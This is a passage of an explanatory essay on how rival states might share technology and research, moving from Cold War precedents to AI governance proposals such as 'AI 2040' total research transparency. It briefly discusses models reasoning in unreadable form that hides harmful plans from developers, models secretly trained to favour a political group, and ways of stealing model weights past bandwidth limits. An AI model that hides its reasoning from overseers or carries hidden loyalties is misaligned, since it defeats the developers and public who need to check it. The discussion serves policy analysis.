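Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer even if Reagan was sincere. The shield did not exist yet, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989, so a later president would have had to share it. By then both countries were supposed to have given up the missiles that made the United States take Soviet wishes seriously. American officials would also have had a strong argument for refusing, since knowing how a shield works helps an attacker get past it.

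Gorbachev did not particularly want the shield either. He said the Soviet Union would not build one and would respond differently. The *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) on the final session records that the summit ended without an agreement because Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of space-based defences to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. If Gorbachev had believed that his country would receive the technology, he would have had less reason to insist on this limit.

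In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader delivers something in almost every stage, and the follower can stop cooperating as soon as the deliveries stop. The follower therefore does not have to trust a promise about the distant future. If the United States had supplied the Soviet Union with a few milk factories in 1986, that would have been better evidence of American intentions than a treaty about the late 1990s.

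### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons.

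This offer was credible because the United States also stood to benefit, which is the reason Reagan later gave for his own offer. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so good locks on Soviet weapons made the United States safer. The United States could also share the idea immediately, and it asked for nothing in return.

The same features limit what such sharing can achieve. Describing a lock to another country does not show whether that country has fitted one. The locks did nothing to slow the arms race, because the United States had not made them part of a bargain. Engineers built later locks deeper into the warhead so that nobody could bypass them, which made it harder to explain the lock without explaining the weapon.

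Suspicion about other matters can also end exchanges about safety. In 1994, American nuclear laboratories began working with Russian and Chinese ones on preventing accidents and theft. The work with Russia continued until 2005, but the work with China ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

### Which AI knowledge could a leader share?

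Bucknall and colleagues look for the AI equivalent of these locks. They warn that joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden weakness in shared software. By these standards, they find that methods for verifying agreements and shared safety procedures are probably the most suitable subjects. Other kinds of knowledge are riskier to share:

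| Knowledge | How it improves safety | What else the follower might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for verifying agreements | Each state can check the other's promises | Little, if the two states develop them together |
| Procedures for testing models and handling accidents | Fewer accidents | Little |
| Tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons | Developers can spot dangerous models | Hints about how to build the weapons |
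| Ways to protect model weights from theft | Criminals and terrorists are less likely to get them | Knowledge of how the leader protects its own |
| Training that makes models follow instructions | Models are less likely to do something harmful | More useful and capable models |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also much better at doing what its users want. A leader that shared its best version of the method would make its rival's models both safer and more useful.

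Even a pure safety method could have this effect indirectly, because a developer that can control its models better may feel able to use them for riskier work, including AI research. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Help that closes the gap could therefore make the follower less cautious.

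Bucknall and colleagues consider safety research that would help both sides even without a promise of restraint. A trade like the one Stafford and Trager describe would need to offer something more valuable, equivalent to civilian nuclear power. For AI, that might be models for medicine, science and industry. Nuclear suppliers could share reactors while withholding enrichment plants, but AI has no comparable dividing line, because many of the methods that improve a model for medicine also improve one for hacking.

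The leader could instead let the follower use its models without explaining how they work. This would reveal less, though the follower could still train its own models on the outputs. It would also have the same weakness as payments, because the follower would fall further behind in its own research, and once it could no longer threaten to race, the leader could cut off its access.

Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might share all its research up to a certain date. An intelligence explosion would make that date hard to set. If progress ran at ten times today's speed, the leader would have to release its methods after about five weeks to keep the follower only one year of present-day progress behind. The leader would also have to keep its newer methods secret, because a follower that could read them in published papers would have no reason to give up anything in exchange.

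### A leader that expects to stay ahead

The leader in Stafford and Trager's model has reason to share technology both because it might lose the race and because the follower's accidents might harm it. A leader that expects an intelligence explosion to make its advantage permanent no longer has the first reason, however high the stakes are.

The leader may also fear that the follower will turn the technology against it. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries that divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. If they come into conflict, they fight over everything the two have produced. The follower has not promised restraint, so it can use shared technology for weapons as well as goods.

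Suppose that conflict is certain, that each country gets a share of the goods equal to its share of the weapons, and that the leader has resources worth 1. The two countries then end up with:

| Follower's resources | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A very weak follower spends everything on weapons, so the leader loses more than a third of what it had if it helps raise the follower's technology from 0.1 to 0.33. Above 0.33, the follower also produces more goods, and the leader gets half of everything the two countries produce. But even if the follower caught up completely, the leader would have slightly less than it did when the follower was at 0.1. If the follower began at 0.2, the leader would gain only by helping it rise above about 0.68. Camacho and colleagues therefore expect a leader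 to block the transfer when it is far ahead, conflict is likely and the follower cannot absorb much of the technology.

Cross-border patent data from 1995 to 2018 fit this prediction. Camacho and colleagues use sanctions to measure conflict, and find that less technology flowed from leaders to followers in pairs of countries in conflict than in other pairs, particularly when the technology gap was large. However, sanctions disrupt business directly, so the flow might have fallen even if no government had considered its military effects. Patents are also public documents, unlike the training methods that AI companies keep secret.

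A dominant leader might still share knowledge if it feared an accident in its rival's laboratories, or if the rival could threaten to sabotage its data centres, which Stafford and Trager's model leaves out. Otherwise, the leader is most likely to offer a trade before an intelligence explosion begins, while it is still unsure of winning. But at that stage the follower may be close enough behind to prefer racing to accepting the trade.

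## Publishing nearly all frontier AI research

The United States and China could both publish almost everything their AI companies learn, instead of trading selected technology for restraint. The AI Futures Project recommended this in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, its plan for an agreement between the two countries. The group expects leading developers and much of the American government to dislike the idea.

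### Four ways to handle research secrets

AI 2040 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with AI 2040 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, lists four principles of the plan. One is a ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. Another is "total research transparency", which means publishing nearly all research from the most advanced AI projects. If one country objected to another's research, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

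Publishing nearly all frontier AI research makes transparency inseparable from knowledge sharing. When an American company publishes a training method, Chinese officials can see what the company is doing, and Chinese companies can learn to do the same.

The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three alternatives. Under all four, each government could check the other's compliance with the agreement without relying on trust, and the public could keep using advanced models.

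| Arrangement | What leaves the research data centre | Who sees the research | What stays secret | Share of progress in methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all methods, code and results | Everyone | Model weights, some training data and some settings | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports, and researchers who go home | Researchers and auditors from both countries | Whatever the auditors remove from the reports | About 47% |
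| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing except finished models | Researchers and auditors who stay on site | Methods as well as weights | About 14% |
| A halt to large-scale research | No new research | Inspectors check that none is happening | Methods that companies already have | No new methods to leak |

Under the first three arrangements, finished models also move to other secure data centres, where customers use them.

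Algorithmic security would be the most burdensome option. Researchers can remember many methods, so they and the auditors would have to stay on site and could not send information out. Governments and the public would have to trust the auditors' judgement, because they would see almost none of the evidence behind it. A halt avoids this problem but belongs mainly to a different plan, in which nobody develops new models. In the main scenario, the halt lasts only about six months, in 2029.

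### How the public would see the research

Under total research transparency, companies would train models and run experiments only at special research sites. Separate data centres would run only approved models for customers. Anyone could send requests to these models, but only the models' answers could leave the data centres.

Suppose an American company discovers a training method that halves the compute a model needs. Monitoring equipment at the research site records the code, the results and the written reasoning of any AI systems that helped. Anyone, including a Chinese researcher, can ask to see these records, and a copy of whatever leaves the site goes into a public database. The model weights stay in a sealed database that not even the company's staff can view. Both governments would still need ways to confirm that the records were true and complete.

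People outside the companies could also buy computing time at the research sites. They could test a model halfway through training, or ask an AI system to search the records and write a report. AI systems that do AI research would run only at these sites, under extra controls.

To protect the weights, the plan limits all data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second, and users bid for a share of this capacity. One megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words of English, so even a long description of a new method could leave in a fraction of a second. A one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days to copy out at the full rate, or more than three years if a thief got only 1 per cent of the capacity.

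The limit is therefore weak protection against someone who controls the whole connection for two weeks. It works better together with the public copy of all outgoing data, which would let many people check for unusual traffic. A thief might still disguise pieces of a model as ordinary reports.

### What the leak estimates rest on

The AI Futures Project calls its leak estimates very rough guesses and says its members are not security experts. The estimates depend partly on how much progress comes from ideas that are easy to pass on, such as a better model design, and how much comes from very large training datasets. This is why the estimated leak stays well below 100 per cent even when companies publish nearly everything.

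Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for some ability by a factor of 100. If the percentages apply to the number of times compute requirements halve, a secret project would need about 22 times less compute under total transparency, 9 times less under filtered transparency and 2 times less under algorithmic security. Full publication therefore helps a secret project more than filtered reports do, but even with filtered reports the project would learn a great deal from researchers who go home.

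The estimates don't cover how quickly methods would leak. A published method reaches a secret project at once, whereas one that spreads through conversations might take months. During an intelligence explosion, that delay could matter more than the difference between 47 and 67 per cent.

The AI Futures Project's main answer to leaks is to have companies discover fewer new methods. Under the plan, most improvement would come from training models with more compute, which is easier to monitor. But Gan's test of a pause in research suggests that the growing stock of chips would leave less time to respond to cheating.

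### Why publishing might slow a race

A company now has a strong reason to look for better methods because it can use them before its rivals do. If it had to publish each discovery immediately, its rivals would benefit too, and it would have less reason to take risks to make discoveries first.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of how models reason. Many current models work through problems in text that people can read, which helps developers notice when a model plans to do something harmful. A company might get better results by letting a model reason in numbers that people cannot read. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR they did not use such designs. But each company has reason to investigate them in case a competitor does.

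If research records were public, a company could see that nobody else was building such a model, and it would know that competitors could copy its design if it built one first. Under filtered transparency, the company might instead keep its advantage, so it would have a motive to persuade auditors that the design was safer than it was.

Publication would also help other countries catch up. A country that received some of the leader's new strength would have less reason to attack while it still could, as in Fearon's remedy for preventive war. Customers could choose between models from several countries, which would make it harder for one company or government to control everyone's access to AI.

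However, a country with more chips can run more experiments, so it can probably get more out of a published method than its rival can. AI 2040 therefore limits competition over compute too. A follower would also receive the published methods whether or not it kept its other promises, whereas in Stafford and Trager's deal the leader releases discoveries one at a time and can stop. The United States could stop publishing if China cheated, but it could not take back what Chinese researchers had already read.

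The AI Futures Project recommends publication partly to slow the race, but mainly because it is concerned that governments will make bad decisions about safety when the only experts with up-to-date information work for the companies they regulate. If the research were public, independent scientists could find mistakes in a company's safety case, and competitors could point out broken rules. The public could also check whether a company had secretly trained its models to favour a government or political group.

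An essay in Planned Obsolescence by a METR employee describes how much harder this work is without such access. METR had to tie each question to a specific risk to justify asking it, so it could not just ask the companies to describe their training process. For months, only a few METR employees could see and discuss the answers. A friend of the essay's author compared the work to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

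### Bostrom's case for caution

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a less favourable conclusion about publishing code and scientific ideas. His main worry was that if every developer had the same methods, they would be closer together in the last stage of a race to superintelligence. If the leading company needed six more months to make a finished system safe, and several rivals were almost level with it, pausing would probably let one of them win.

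Bostrom also considered safety measures that make AI slower or less capable. A company with a large lead could use a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one and still stay ahead, but a company in a close race would fall behind. This fits the race model he built with Armstrong and Shulman, in which close rivals neglect safety.

The agreement in AI 2040 is meant to solve this problem by having both countries slow down together. Bostrom was mostly considering openness in a race without such an agreement. But the research would stay public if the agreement failed, so the countries might resume racing with almost the same methods, and neither would have a lead it could use to slow down.

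On the other hand, Bostrom saw two important advantages in openness. It would make a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it would bring outsiders into safety research. He thought outsiders might help more with safety than with making AI more capable, because a developer can test whether its system works but can more easily fool itself about whether the system is safe.

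He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety methods seemed clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Openness about a project's goals and who controls it was generally welcome, because rivals who expect to share in a project's success have less reason to race against it. He expected openness about capabilities to have mixed effects, since it would help society prepare but might also intensify the race.

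Bostrom thought early openness about scientific ideas might do little harm, because those ideas would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. He also noted that a company could not promise to share advanced AI if it remained free to become secretive later. When he wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their work. AI 2040 proposes that companies that now guard their methods start publishing them as AI becomes most dangerous, when Bostrom thought openness would be riskiest.

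### Secret projects, misuse and awkward results

Publication makes cheating at known sites easier to notice, because many more people can examine the records. It also makes hidden sites more useful, because the people running them need to do less research of their own. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than secret projects. A government that doubted its ability to find secret projects might reasonably make the opposite choice.

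Terrorists and criminals could also read the published methods. They would not get the leading models' weights, and for now they would need a lot of compute to train comparable models. In an online debate about *AI 2040*, a critic argued that this protection would fail if researchers discovered a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States has restricted military radar technology and nuclear weapons knowledge.

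One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to them if their drawbacks could be reduced. Another participant saw a problem with the critic's alternative, in which American and Chinese officials would watch each other's laboratories but keep the research secret from everyone else. If someone discovered such an efficient method, both governments would know it and could each use it in secret. How serious this danger is depends on whether such a method exists. Another participant guessed that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute.

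Total transparency could also distort safety research. A company that must publish any evidence that its model lies to users may choose an easier test or avoid the subject, while publishing plenty of other work that makes it look responsible. The AI Futures Project calls this "safety theater". Filtered transparency would reduce the temptation, because only auditors and some competitors would see the worst results.

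### Would companies and governments agree?

Companies would lose some of their most valuable property. The METR employee who supports the plan concedes that it would "essentially" wipe out their intellectual property and cost the United States much of its lead over China. Anthropic has argued for keeping America ahead, and says China has nearly caught up partly because Chinese laboratories have illicitly extracted American innovations. It would be hard to persuade a company that objects to this copying to publish the same innovations for free.

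Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union also have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. AI 2040 allows about three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

China's recent policy is mixed. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to China's list of export bans and restrictions. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, central government functions or critical infrastructure. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that such updates were needed to stop core technologies from leaving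 the country.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the draft as routine trade management not aimed at any particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would not stop foreigners from using restricted models over the internet. China could therefore keep publishing a lot of AI research. But it wants to choose what to publish, whereas AI 2040 would require it to reveal new methods by default.

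### When AI finds a dangerous secret

By December 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Neither the companies nor the American government wanted to publish the findings. The companies restricted access to them and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

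The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The agency then pushed back on the reports, saying that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

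Under total research transparency, companies would test unreleased models at the research sites, where anyone can ask for the records. Criminals might have learned about the weaknesses from those records before banks and governments could replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems until the first half of 2027. The plan would therefore need an exception for dangerous discoveries, and officials to decide which ones qualify. If Chinese officials helped decide, they might have to see the weaknesses that American officials wanted to keep from China.

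The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that encryption becomes trustworthy by withstanding open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on its success.

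If Goldwasser is right, a government that stops its own researchers may only let a rival find the same weakness first, but it can still gain time by delaying publication. The companies had been discussing their progress privately with the government since the summer, and VandeHei reports that this stayed secret for months. Users of the affected encryption may have been warned up to several months later than the government, but attackers would also have had less time to exploit the weaknesses before the December call to replace it.
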